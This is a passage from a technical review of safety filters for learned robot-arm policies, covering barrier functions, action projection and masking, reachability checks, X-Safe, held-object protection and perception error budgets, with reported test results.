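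In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) criticizes robotics papers for ignoring this problem. Kim calls a function such as distance minus minimum distance a *candidate*. It becomes a valid barrier function only when someone shows that the robot has an action that satisfies the rule, within its motors' limits, in every state the safety claim covers. Without that step, the guarantee is only that the robot is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

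Many experiments with robot arms model the arm as reaching any commanded speed instantly. Such an arm can always stop, so these experiments hide the difficulty of avoiding fixed obstacles. Kim simulated such an arm with a barrier filter and with a naive check that the next position was clear, and neither version collided in 100 trials per setting. For a robot with momentum, the naive check led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. The barrier filter prevented all collisions at low values of α, but at high values up to 82% of trials ended in a collision.

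Kim also trained two navigation policies by RL, one of them with an extra reward based on the barrier rule. Without a filter, the ordinary policy collided in 19.4% of 500 episodes among 20 moving obstacles, and the policy with the extra reward in 15.6%. Adding the filter reduced these rates to 10.8% and 9.8%. The filter helped more than the extra reward but still allowed collisions, probably because the limits from several obstacles can conflict and because the filter acts only at intervals.

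Nobody seems to have published a reply disputing the critique. How much it matters in practice depends on the arm. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) use the simplified model that Kim describes and state that relying on it requires the arm's controller to follow the commanded speeds closely enough. A slow arm with an empty gripper may well meet this condition. A heavy hammer makes the arm harder to stop, so an α that was safe without the hammer may be too high with it.

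### What to do with a forbidden action

*Projection* replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the policy commands the hand to move towards the glass at 0.30 m/s and sideways at 0.20 m/s, and the limit on approach is 0.16 m/s. Projection reduces the approach speed to 0.16 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. For a whole arm, the filter searches for the joint speeds v that minimize ‖v − v_policy‖² while satisfying the barrier rule at every protected point. This is a *quadratic program*, a standard optimization problem that a computer can solve in a few milliseconds.

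*Action masking* instead restricts the range of actions available to the policy. In *ray masking*, the filter shrinks this range along the direction of the proposed action. If the robot can move at most 10 mm in one step in that direction but only 6 mm is clear, the filter multiplies every step in that direction by 0.6. A 10 mm step becomes 6 mm. A 5 mm step becomes 3 mm, although it was already safe and projection would have left it unchanged.

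Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) prefer masking in *X-Safe* because projection moves every forbidden action to the edge of the safe region, so the robot often has to work close to a collision. But masking also slows the robot down when its proposed step was harmless.

*Reachability analysis* looks further ahead. It calculates all the space the robot could pass through while carrying out a plan, and checks whether any obstacle lies inside. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, apply this to policies that output a chunk of actions at a time. While the robot carries out one chunk, the filter checks the next in two steps:

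1. It divides the chunk into short time intervals. From each joint's speed and its greatest acceleration, it works out the range of angles the joint could pass through in each interval, then the space that the links could occupy.
2. If that space is clear, it looks for a safe way to stop the arm from the end of the chunk. The robot carries out the chunk only if such a stopping plan exists.

If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping plan from the previous round, which the filter has already checked, so it always has a way to stop if the model is right. One weak point is the maximum acceleration, which Jung and colleagues estimated from demonstrations and increased by a small margin.

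In the reported tests, the robots had no collisions on any task when a filter checked each movement before it was made. One task was carrying a bottle past wine glasses with a Franka arm. Without the filter, the same imitation policies collided in 5% to 35% of cases. Some of the most successful policies did much worse with the filter because they had succeeded by breaking the constraints. A few weaker policies completed more tasks safely because the filter pushed them into an approach they would not otherwise have used.

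Another kind of reachability analysis works backwards from failure to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it. The safety value that Tayal and Nambi's network learns to estimate comes from this kind of analysis. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that changing the definition of failure usually means redesigning or retraining a filter based on it.

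### Exploring only in permitted directions

A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing movements that the filter forbids. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") avoids this by placing the filter between the policy and the robot from the first step of RL training. In the version described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), the policy proposes an action, ATACOM converts it into a safe one, and the robot carries out the safe action. The algorithm stores the original proposal with the result, so the policy learns what its proposals lead to after conversion. A standard RL algorithm can therefore train the policy without further changes.

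To convert an action, ATACOM turns each limit into an equation. If a state s is safe when k(s) ≤ 0, ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ for the room that is left:

k(s) + μ = 0

All the combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. ATACOM allows only movements along this surface, so as the hand approaches a limit, the slack shrinks by the same amount. ATACOM also makes the slack change more and more slowly as it runs out, which slows the hand down.

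Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, compared several forms of slack. With the exponential form, the conversion multiplies a step straight towards a single fixed limit by

(βr)² / (1 + (βr)²)

where r is the room left and β is a setting. If β is 20 per metre, a step keeps 99% of its length when half a metre is left, 50% at 5 cm and 4% at 1 cm. Steps parallel to the limit keep their full length. The researchers introduced another form that leaves actions almost unchanged far from any limit.

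Liu and colleagues trained policies in simulation for TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with two arms. On the physical robot, one policy reached for two objects on bookcase shelves in 25 trials, succeeding in 90% with no collisions. A motion-capture system supplied the objects' positions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs near-perfect perception and a controller that follows commands accurately. Even with the method, the robot still averaged 9.2 collisions over 2 million training steps in a harder simulated task, carrying a cup near a moving person.

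The conversion also shrinks steps away from the limit, by the same factor as steps towards it, so a robot 1 cm from a shelf can retreat at only 4% of the speed the policy outputs. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) corrects this. Its method first checks whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignores the limits it would move away from, so in this example the step back from the shelf keeps its full length.

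Magliano and colleagues tested the change only in simulation, on a drone and on robot arms that strike an air hockey puck with a mallet. When the constraints were known, policies learned faster and generally performed better in the end. Violations stayed close to zero but were somewhat higher early in training. The faster strikes may also have caused small violations, because the filter's model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. Kim warns about the same problem, a gap between commanded and actual motion.

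### X-Safe: sampling the space around the arm

X-Safe (Beaudin and colleagues, June 2026) cites Kim's critique and replaces the barrier function with many quick collision checks in a simulator that contains a copy of the robot and the scene.

X-Safe treats each pose of a seven-joint arm as a point in a space with seven dimensions, one per joint. Around the arm's present pose lies a small box containing every pose it could reach in one step. On the Franka arm, a joint can turn by at most 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees, per step. For each proposed action, the filter then does the following:

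1. It picks 1,024 random poses in the box, adds 28 more around the present pose and the proposed one, and checks them all for collisions.
2. If too many poses collide, it searches from each colliding pose back towards the arm's path for the last clear one. It cuts the box with a flat boundary there and throws away the far side.
3. It samples again inside the remaining shape, a *polytope*, and repeats up to 12 times until a statistical test finds few enough collisions.
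4. If the test passes, the filter shrinks the proposed action by ray masking, so that the arm stays inside the polytope.
5. If the test never passes, a fallback moves the arm to the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope, which takes it away from the boundaries.

For a chunk of actions, the filter repeats the process from each predicted pose.

Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL on a simulated Franka arm that had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it in another. The policy had learned by imitation. Each method had 200 attempts of up to 2,000 steps.

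| Filter | Success | Time steps in collision | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 |

The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision figure as 0.02% instead of 0.04%, a difference too small to affect the comparison. Both figures are shares of time steps, which are hard to convert into shares of attempts. At 0.04%, about 85 steps in the 200 attempts involved a collision, and these could have come from a few attempts or from as many as 85. The unfiltered policy's 73.3% includes attempts in which the arm hit things on the way.

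X-Safe changed the action in 54.2% of time steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL, but it reduced the success rate far less. The fallback explains much of this difference. The arm used it in only 4% of steps, but when the researchers replaced it with a simple stop, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

On a physical xArm7, another imitation policy put an object into a bin, with a cylinder standing in its usual path. The arm made 25 runs with the X-Safe filter and 25 without it. Without the filter, it hit the cylinder in every run, sometimes hard enough to knock it over and sometimes only lightly, and succeeded in 13 runs (52%). With the filter, it hit nothing and succeeded in 11 (44%), a small enough difference that the filter may not have reduced the success rate. The filter increased the time per successful run from 54 to 97 seconds. Most of the remaining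 failures were loops in which the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it away again.

With no collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as 11%. The test included an extra safeguard that triggered the fallback whenever an action came very close to the edge of the polytope.

#### What the guarantee covers

With the researchers' settings, X-Safe guarantees at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of a given polytope's volume is in collision. For a chunk of ten actions, the chance that at least one polytope exceeds that 2% limit is at most 5%.

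This does not limit the risk of the particular action the robot takes. If the robot picked a random pose from a polytope that was 2% unsafe, it would collide 2% of the time. But a policy reaching between two cans repeatedly aims for the same narrow region, and the unsafe 2% may lie there. With seven joints, all the actions that turn every joint in one particular combination of directions fill 1/128 of the original box, or 0.8%, so they could all cause collisions without breaking the 2% limit.

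Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that reading the guarantee as a collision risk assumes the robot chooses its action at random. They consider this reasonable because the robot takes only one action from each polytope, and the 28 extra samples help by checking the area around the intended path. The collision rates they measured in a few tasks were far below 2%, which gives this reading empirical support. A smaller problem is that the paper's formula calls for about 2,120 samples at these settings, about twice the number used, so the stated 0.5% does not strictly apply to these runs.

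The guarantee also covers only poses. Like the models Kim criticizes, it assumes that the arm goes where it is commanded to go, though this is more plausible when the steps are very small. More fundamentally, X-Safe checks only for collisions, so it cannot represent hazards such as spilling a liquid.

### When the robot is holding something

The filter also has to protect a held tool as if it were part of the arm, which tightens the limits. If the barrier rule allows a point to approach an obstacle at 0.16 m/s, the wrist can turn at 1.6 rad/s when the point nearest the obstacle is a fingertip 0.1 m from the wrist, but at only 0.4 rad/s when it is a tool tip 0.4 m from the wrist.

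Wilkinson and colleagues built a filter that automatically accounts for objects the robot is holding. Cameras and laser scanners mark which small cells of the workspace are occupied. The filter then solves a standard equation from physics to produce a barrier function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. It applies the barrier rule to several hundred points spread over the arm, and treats obstacles as slightly larger than they are to cover the gaps between the points.

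When the gripper closes on an object, the filter takes a box around the object from an image detector and enlarges it by the distance the object might shift in the grip. It then removes the parts of the box that the cameras show to be empty and places points on what remains. It also deletes the object from the obstacle map so that the arm doesn't try to avoid what it is holding.

The allowance for shifting could be several centimetres at the hammer's head for the uncorrected grip that Gupta, Mirzaee and Yuan simulated. With a margin that wide, the filter may reject a movement through a narrow gap that the hammer would have fit through. A firmer grip would need a smaller margin, so the filter could permit more movements.

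Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, with obstacles near the objects or along the path the robot carried them. They compared it with VLSA, which protects only the end effector. Each row covers 1,600 attempts.

| Filter | Success | No collision | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
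| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

Including the held object in the check reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 23.3% to 8.8%. The robot safely completed about the same share of attempts with VLPSA as with VLSA, but it collided three times as often with VLSA and left the task unfinished more often with VLPSA. VLPSA is therefore the better choice where a collision does more harm than a failed attempt, as is usually the case near glassware.

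Some collisions remained because an obstacle was never visible or the object slipped far in the gripper. The researchers demonstrated the filter on a physical Franka arm as it carried a banana through clutter to a bowl, but they did not report a collision rate over repeated trials.

Agarwal's filter protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one hazard as it moves. In simulation, it cut collisions with that hazard from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes, and on a small physical arm from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16. The filter has no protected shape for a held object. If no action satisfies all of its limits, the robot carries out the policy's original action, so it is unprotected in the most difficult situations. RAIL and X-Safe both have a fallback for this case.

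### Contact that the task needs

A filter that prevents all contact would also stop the robot from picking anything up. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore remove the object to be picked up and its destination from the obstacle map. On the physical arm, an image detector draws a box around each, and the filter ignores everything inside the boxes.

Removing the bowl from the map exempts the whole arm, because every point on the arm is checked against the same map. The filter then allows the gripper to touch the bowl, but it no longer prevents the elbow from knocking the bowl off the table. A glass standing partly inside the bowl's box also loses some protection. A stricter filter could exempt only one pair of surfaces for one stage of the task. For example, it could allow a hammer's head to touch the nail during the strike but keep the forearm clear of the nail throughout.

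Picking up and setting down an object need some leeway even without an exemption. An object on a table is already in contact with it when the gripper closes, so h starts at or below zero. The barrier rule then requires the object to move away from the table, as it does when lifted. Setting it down conflicts with the rule unless the filter has approved the destination.

Within an exempted area, distance no longer limits the robot's speed, so the robot needs another safeguard. A low speed limit near the target, together with a force limit once contact begins, would provide it. Agarwal's filter needs no exemption because it covers only hazards that the robot should never touch.

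### Carrying things through rooms

When the robot drives, every part of the arm and its load moves with the base. If the base turns at 0.5 rad/s while the load reaches 0.8 m from the base's centre, the far end of the load swings sideways at 0.4 m/s even though the arm is still. A full turn on the spot sweeps a circle 1.6 m across, too wide for many hallways. The filter therefore has to check the load against walls and door frames whenever the base moves, and combine the speeds of base and arm before applying any limit.

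Many wheeled bases also cannot move sideways, so they may be unable to make the nearest safe movement for the hand. Liu and colleagues extended ATACOM to such bases by building this restriction into the model that converts actions. In simulation, their robot learned to cross a room while another robot drove around without avoiding it, and it had far fewer collisions than a policy trained by ordinary RL. A simple hand-written controller with ATACOM did even better, so the filter mattered more here than the learned policy.

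The load can also limit how hard the robot may brake. A base moving at 0.5 m/s that slows at 1 m/s² stops in 12.5 cm. During the stop, the water in a cup 8 cm wide rises by about 4 mm at the front edge, more if it sloshes. Halving the deceleration halves the rise but doubles the stopping distance to 25 cm. A filter that assumed the robot could always brake at full strength would start braking too late, and the robot would have to either hit the obstacle or spill the water.

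Liu and colleagues tested driving and carrying separately. In the carrying task, the robot moved a cup across a table while a person reached for things nearby. In 25 trials on the physical robot, with sugar in the cup instead of water, there were no collisions, and nothing spilled in 96% of the trials. The constraints listed for this task cover collisions but not the tilt of the cup, so keeping it upright seems to have depended on the policy.

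## From sensor readings to constraint checks

A safety filter can protect a glass only if it receives the glass's position. In many tests, the simulator supplies that position. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this to test the control method without perception errors. On a physical robot, software has to work out the position from sensor readings, and each step can add an error that the filter cannot detect.

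### From a depth image to an object

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) each present a filter that covers every step from sensor readings to constraint checks. Both filters ran in simulation on the vision-language-action model π0.5, which was not retrained.

The constraint check begins with a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. A pixel u columns to the right of the image's centre, with depth Z, represents a point uZ/f to the right of the camera's optical axis, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 600, a pixel 120 columns to the right of the centre with a depth of 0.8 m represents a point 16 cm to the right of the axis.

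A stereo camera calculates depth from how far a spot shifts between the images from two lenses. If the lenses are a distance B apart, an error of δ pixels in the shift changes the depth by about

error = Z²δ / (fB)

With lenses 50 mm apart and a half-pixel error, the measured depth is off by 11 mm at 0.8 m and 43 mm at 1.6 m.

Clear glass and shiny metal cause much larger errors. Light passes through a wineglass, so the camera may measure the distance to the wall behind it. A polished pan reflects light from elsewhere, which can leave holes in the depth image or put the pan's surface at the wrong distance.

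Next, a segmentation network outlines each object. Zhen and colleagues gave theirs a fixed list of ten descriptions, including "bottle", "plate", "cup" and "blue moka pot". If a phone on the table matches none of them, the network doesn't outline it, and the filter treats the space it occupies as empty.

Leaving objects out of the constraint checks measurably reduces safety. Zhen and colleagues called an episode safe if no object outside the task moved by more than 1 cm. With a filter that protected one chosen obstacle from the gripper, 72.9% of 1,600 episodes were safe. Extending the filter to every object the network could detect raised this to 82.8%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful fell from 55.6% to 46.3% because the gripper had less room to work.

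Software then converts the outlined pixels into points in space and fits a simple shape around them. It also needs the camera's exact position and angle relative to the arm. If the calibrated angle is wrong by 1 degree, the computed position of a point 0.8 m away shifts by 14 mm.

Park and colleagues fit the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points. For a bottle 24 cm tall and 7 cm wide, that ellipsoid reaches almost 9 cm above the bottle's top, so the arm may take an unnecessary detour. Noise can also make the ellipsoid too small, and if no camera shows the back of the bottle, the ellipsoid may not cover that side.

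### Keeping track of what moves

Park and colleagues fit each shape once at the start and then update only its centre, 20 times a second, so if the bottle falls over, its ellipsoid stays upright. The fallen bottle extends 12 cm horizontally from its centre but the ellipsoid only about 4 cm, which leaves nearly 8 cm of bottle unprotected at each end.

When the robot's arm blocks the view, the software keeps using the object's last known position. If the object moves at 0.1 m/s for half a second behind the arm, that position is wrong by 5 cm. The software can also confuse two objects after one has hidden the other, although it compares their colours to prevent this.

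The robot also has to track the tool it is holding. Zhen and colleagues refine the object's pose in the gripper for a short time after the grasp, then assume that it moves rigidly with the hand. If a hammer slips later, the filter keeps checking constraints using the hammer's old pose in the gripper.

SimToolReal uses cameras to update its estimate of the tool's pose 30 times a second throughout the task. A tool tip moving at 0.8 m/s travels about 27 mm between updates. Kedia and colleagues added random delays and noise to the pose during RL training, which teaches the policy to tolerate such errors. A separate filter doesn't benefit from that training, so it needs its own allowance for delay and noise in the pose.

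### From distance to permitted action

The filter now computes the shortest distance between each protected part of the robot and each obstacle. This takes 20.4 of the 26.8 milliseconds that Zhen and colleagues' filter needs per step. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter instead checks sample points on the arm. The filter in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) does too, and it enlarges the obstacles to allow for the gaps between points. On a square grid with 20 mm between points, a spot on the arm can be up to 14 mm from the nearest point, so the filter must enlarge obstacles by at least that much.

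Zhen and colleagues subtract the required margin from each distance, which gives the room left, h, for each part. They then combine the results into one constraint value per obstacle:

H = −(1/β) · ln( e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂) + … )

This *soft minimum* is close to the smallest h but changes smoothly when a different part of the arm becomes the nearest, which helps the optimization. It is never greater than the smallest h. With β at 100 per metre, two parts with 20 mm of room each give an H of 13 mm. The estimate is therefore conservative, but only for the points that the search found.

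Finally, the filter applies the barrier rule to H and picks the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal. If no action satisfies every constraint, Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm. Zhen and colleagues' filter instead allows constraint violations but penalizes them heavily in the optimization, so it always has an action to output.

With the complete filter of Zhen and colleagues, 97.4% of episodes were safe, compared with 21.3% for π0.5 alone. Leaving out the held object reduced this to 77.5%, and leaving out the upper arm reduced it to 68.4%. But these tests exclude much of what goes wrong on real hardware. The simulator supplied the depth images and identified which objects the robot was supposed to touch, and the obstacles didn't move, so they only had to be reconstructed once, at the start.

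Park and colleagues tested what happens when that last condition fails. They added an obstacle that moved for 1.5 seconds during the task and compared three versions of the system. The figures below are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 21% | 71% |
| Objects located at every step | 27% | 27% |

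With a moving obstacle, the filter that used an outdated position was hardly better than no filter. It did better than the other filter when obstacles were still, partly because the simulator gave it their exact outlines, which the other filter had to find in the images.

*SQ-CBF* (2026) provides some evidence from a physical arm. A non-expert steered the arm, which had a depth camera on its wrist. The filter fitted objects with rounded shapes that follow them more closely than ellipsoids do. All 10 trials succeeded in each of two experiments.

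### An error budget

Park and colleagues' processing chain takes 49.3 milliseconds per control step, just within the 50 available at 20 steps a second. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 25 mm in that time. On a physical robot, the camera and motors add further delays, so the total time from image to movement could plausibly be 100 milliseconds.

Suppose the arm can brake at 2.5 m/s² and holds a 0.3 m tool whose angle is uncertain by 3 degrees. The following allowances would then cover the errors:

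| Source of error | At 0.5 m/s | At 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Movement during the 100 ms delay | 50 mm | 10 mm |
| Braking distance | 50 mm | 2 mm |
| Depth error | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Error at the tool's tip | 16 mm | 16 mm |
| Total | 126 mm | 38 mm |

Slowing the arm removes most of the first two items but doesn't reduce the last two, which add up to 26 mm. A minimum distance of 20 mm is therefore too small for this robot at any speed. The filter can reduce the allowance as the arm slows down, so it doesn't have to keep the arm 126 mm away from everything.

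Adding the items assumes they all reach their worst values together. If the depth and angle errors are random and independent, they typically combine to √(10² + 16²), or 19 mm, instead of 26 mm. The plain sum is the better choice when one fault, such as a badly calibrated camera, could cause both errors. An obstacle moving at 0.1 m/s needs a further allowance of 30 mm, the distance it covers in the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to react and stop from 0.5 m/s.

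The error allowance works for errors of a known size. No reasonable allowance is large enough if the camera measures the distance to a wall half a metre behind a wineglass instead of the distance to the glass. The robot needs other protection against objects it has missed.

### Collisions that the filter records as safe

Suppose the minimum distance is 20 mm and the camera overestimates the distance to a glass by 25 mm. When the hand touches the glass, the filter calculates a distance of 25 mm, so h is +5 mm. With α at 2 per second, the barrier rule still allows the hand to push forward at up to 10 mm/s, and the filter logs no violation.

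Developers therefore can't verify a filter from its own distance readings. They need a separate measurement of where things are, such as one from a motion-capture system. Rober, Jia and How (*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, 2026) used motion capture to track a four-legged robot as it walked past two obstacles. The robot's estimate of the distance it had walked was up to 18% too short, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm.

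The robot crossed an obstacle's safety boundary in 3 of 10 runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in none of 10 with a filter that allowed for the errors. If the two filters worked equally well, all three crossings would still fall in the first group about one time in ten, so the test is stronger evidence that the ordinary filter can fail than that the other filter is better.

### Allowing for a known error

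The simplest remedy is to enlarge every obstacle by the largest expected error e:

h = measured distance − minimum distance − e

If the camera never overestimates the distance by more than e, the true distance stays above the minimum whenever h is positive. Beaudin and colleagues repeated their X-Safe test with an obstacle position estimated from camera images. They enlarged the obstacle by 2 mm, the calibration error they had calculated, and recorded no collisions in 20 runs. That result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

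Larger allowances reduce the space in which the robot can move. An 80 mm gripper centered in a 130 mm gap has 25 mm of clearance on each side. It can pass if the minimum distance is 20 mm, but not if an additional allowance of 10 mm raises the required clearance to 30 mm.

*Measurement-robust* barrier functions build the error into the barrier rule itself. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced the idea and tested it on a simulated Segway. The ordinary rule for an action u can be written

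a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0

Here x is the true state of the robot and its surroundings. The term a(x) covers the room left and how it would change without any new command, and b(x)u is the change that the action causes. A real robot has only an estimate x̂, and Rober and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with that:

- *Point-based* filters use the estimate and subtract a safety term ρ, so the rule becomes a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ρ ≥ 0. They tend to allow collisions when errors grow.
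- *Set-based* filters accept only an action that would be safe in every state the robot might be in. If an obstacle could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no way around it is safe in every case, and the robot may stall.

Rober and colleagues combine the two. They take the worst case of the first term over all possible states s, but use the estimate for the second:

min over s of a(s) + b(x̂)u ≥ 0

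When an arm follows speed commands exactly and the obstacle is fixed, the robust rule gives the same result as enlarging the obstacle. If the measured clearance is 50 mm and α is 2 per second, the ordinary rule allows an approach at 0.10 m/s. If the measurement could be off by up to 20 mm, the clearance could be as small as 30 mm, so the robust rule lowers the limit to 0.06 m/s. When the robot has momentum, the robust rule does more than enlarging the obstacle would, because it can also allow for errors in the estimated speed.

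The filter's estimate of the obstacle's direction can still be wrong. If the glass is on the other side of the hand from where the filter places it, moving "away" brings the hand closer. After choosing an action, the filter can check whether such an error could make the action unsafe, but an action that fails the check has no safety guarantee.

Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to supply ρ, which made the filter faster and less cautious but gave up the guarantee. They compared the methods on a simulated drone, with 1,000 flights past an obstacle for each method and noise level:

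| Filter | Collisions, noise 0.1 | Collisions, noise 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Point-based, self-adjusting | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Combined | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Combined, with learned ρ | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The set-based filter also ran out of time on 2% to 3% of flights. In a simpler, two-dimensional simulation, the robot often took much longer to get around the obstacle with this filter than with the others.

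Tuning these filters is difficult. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), a larger ρ gives stronger protection, but if ρ is too large, the commands change sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a tracked robot drove near the edge of a raised platform while its position error varied. A version with fixed settings made the robot brake early and stray further from its path, while one with adjustable settings became unsafe.

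There is less evidence from arms. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a person repeatedly steering a humanoid's hand towards a box. With a suitable setting, a robust filter changed the movement each time and prevented a collision.

### Getting the error bound from data

All of these methods need a known limit on the error. *Conformal prediction* derives one from test measurements without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

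Suppose a developer places objects at known positions, makes 99 measurements and records how far each one over-reads the distance. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th as the allowance. If the next measurement comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th is at most 5%. In general, for n measurements and an accepted failure rate δ, the allowance is the error with rank

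k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 measurements, with the largest error as the allowance. A rate of 0.1% requires 999.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, for example if somebody bumps the camera or the evening sun shines on the table. It is also an average over all objects. If 4% of the measurements involve clear glass and all of those are badly wrong, the 5% limit can still be met while the filter protects no glass. A developer can calibrate separately for glass, but then the software has to recognize glass.

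The limit applies to a single measurement, but a 20-second task with 20 checks a second involves 400 measurements. To set a limit that covers a whole task, the developer can record the largest error in each of many complete attempts and rank those errors instead. The filter should be running during these attempts, because it changes where the arm goes and so what the cameras record.

### Space that no camera has measured

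An error bound doesn't account for an object missing from the scene description. Along the line of sight of a depth measurement, the space in front of the measured surface is empty, the surface is occupied, and the space behind it is unknown. A cautious filter treats unknown space as occupied until a camera has observed it.

This rule covers objects hidden behind other objects or behind the robot. A forearm 10 cm wide, half a metre from the camera, hides a strip 20 cm wide one metre from the camera. The rule could have prevented some of the collisions that remained in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, which involved obstacles that were never visible.

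If the robot treats space its camera can't see as occupied, the area hidden by its own arm can block its path, including the area around the gripper where it has to work. A second camera at a different angle reduces the problem, and the robot can also look into a space with a wrist camera before reaching into it.

The rule does not protect clear glass. If the camera measures the wall behind a wineglass, the software marks everything in front of the wall as empty, including the space the wineglass occupies, and the filter receives false information that this space is free.

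### Unknown weight and friction

Images also can't show how heavy or slippery an object is. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated two arms that passed a box from one to the other. The policy had learned by imitation. Their filter checks a planned movement in four steps:

1. It simulates the whole movement once with the most likely values, a mass of 0.25 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.5.
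2. It finds the moments closest to failure, using a risk score g between 0 and 1. For the grip, g is the share of the available friction in use. For the motors, it is the share of the available torque.
3. It recalculates only those moments for other possible values, in this case 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.
4. It averages g over the combinations, weighted by their probability p, and permits the movement only if the average S is below 0.75 at every such moment.

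S = Σ p(mass, friction) · g(mass, friction)

The filter rejected the movement because its highest risk scores were 0.733 for the grip and 0.781 for the motors. The researchers then narrowed the range of possible values to imitate the effect of a careful test lift. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the filter permitted the same movement.

The filter could permit a movement once a robot has learned more about the object through a test lift, but no robot actually performed the lift. The filter also has no safe alternative when it rejects a movement. Kim and colleagues describe intervention triggered by uncertainty as an immature area of research.

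The filter can also permit a seriously risky movement because it uses the average. If there is a 30% chance that g is 1, meaning the box is certain to slip, and a 70% chance that g is 0.4, the average is 0.58 and the filter permits the movement. A limit on the probability of slipping would reject the movement.

### Detecting a collision after it starts

When every earlier check has missed an object, the robot can still detect that it has hit something. The controller uses a model of the arm to calculate the torque each joint should need, and attributes any difference from the measured torque to contact. Because the measurements are noisy, it smooths the difference before comparing it with an alarm threshold. If contact adds a steady torque τ, the smoothed value after time t is

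r(t) = τ(1 − e^(−t/T))

where T sets the amount of smoothing. With T at 20 milliseconds and a threshold of 2 newton-metres, a contact that adds 8 newton-metres triggers the alarm after 6 milliseconds, and one that adds 2.5 triggers it after 32.

In the stiff impact described earlier, the force rises to 224 newtons within 14 milliseconds. If the blow lands 0.4 m from the joint and its torque reaches the sensor immediately, this alarm triggers after about 3 milliseconds, when the force is 71 newtons. If the motors need another 5 milliseconds to respond, the force reaches about 170 newtons before they do, so detection mainly shortens the push that follows the initial impact.

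A joint-torque threshold also misses light contact. A 300 g glass that is 15 cm tall and 6 cm wide at the base tips over when something pushes its rim with 0.6 newtons. At 0.4 m from the joint, that push adds only 0.24 newton-metres of torque, far below the threshold. A lower threshold would cause false alarms, especially with tools. A 520 g hammer held 0.4 m from the joint adds 2 newton-metres, enough to set off the alarm by itself unless the arm's model includes the hammer.

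Touch sensors can be much more sensitive. With the 0.1-newton threshold that Lin and colleagues used, fingertip sensors would detect the push that tips the glass. But a touch sensor works only where it covers the robot, and a hammer or knife normally has none.

### When the policy and the filter fail together

A filter can block a policy's mistake only if the filter doesn't fail at the same time. Suppose the policy steers towards a glass in 2% of attempts, and the filter fails to detect the glass in 2% of attempts. If these failures are independent, both happen in 0.04% of attempts. If both happen because the glass is missing from an image that the policy and the filter share, they can coincide in up to 2% of attempts, which is fifty times as often.

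Park and colleagues' filter uses the same cameras as its policy, π0.5. It must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, so that it can stop treating that object as an obstacle. It does this by finding the part of the image that one component of π0.5 gives the most weight, which takes less than a millisecond and needs no extra training.

If the policy is moving the robot toward the wrong object, the filter may exempt that object from protection. To reduce this risk, the researchers exempt an object only when it gets clearly more of the policy's attention than any other. This helps when attention is spread across several objects, but not when it is concentrated on the wrong one.

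Measurements by Park and colleagues suggest that the two failures are linked. In 80 attempts at long tasks, they measured how strongly the network focused on the correct object early on. A randomly chosen successful attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. They see this link as an advantage, because a better policy would also make the filter better. The link also means that the filter's information is likely to be worst when the policy does badly.

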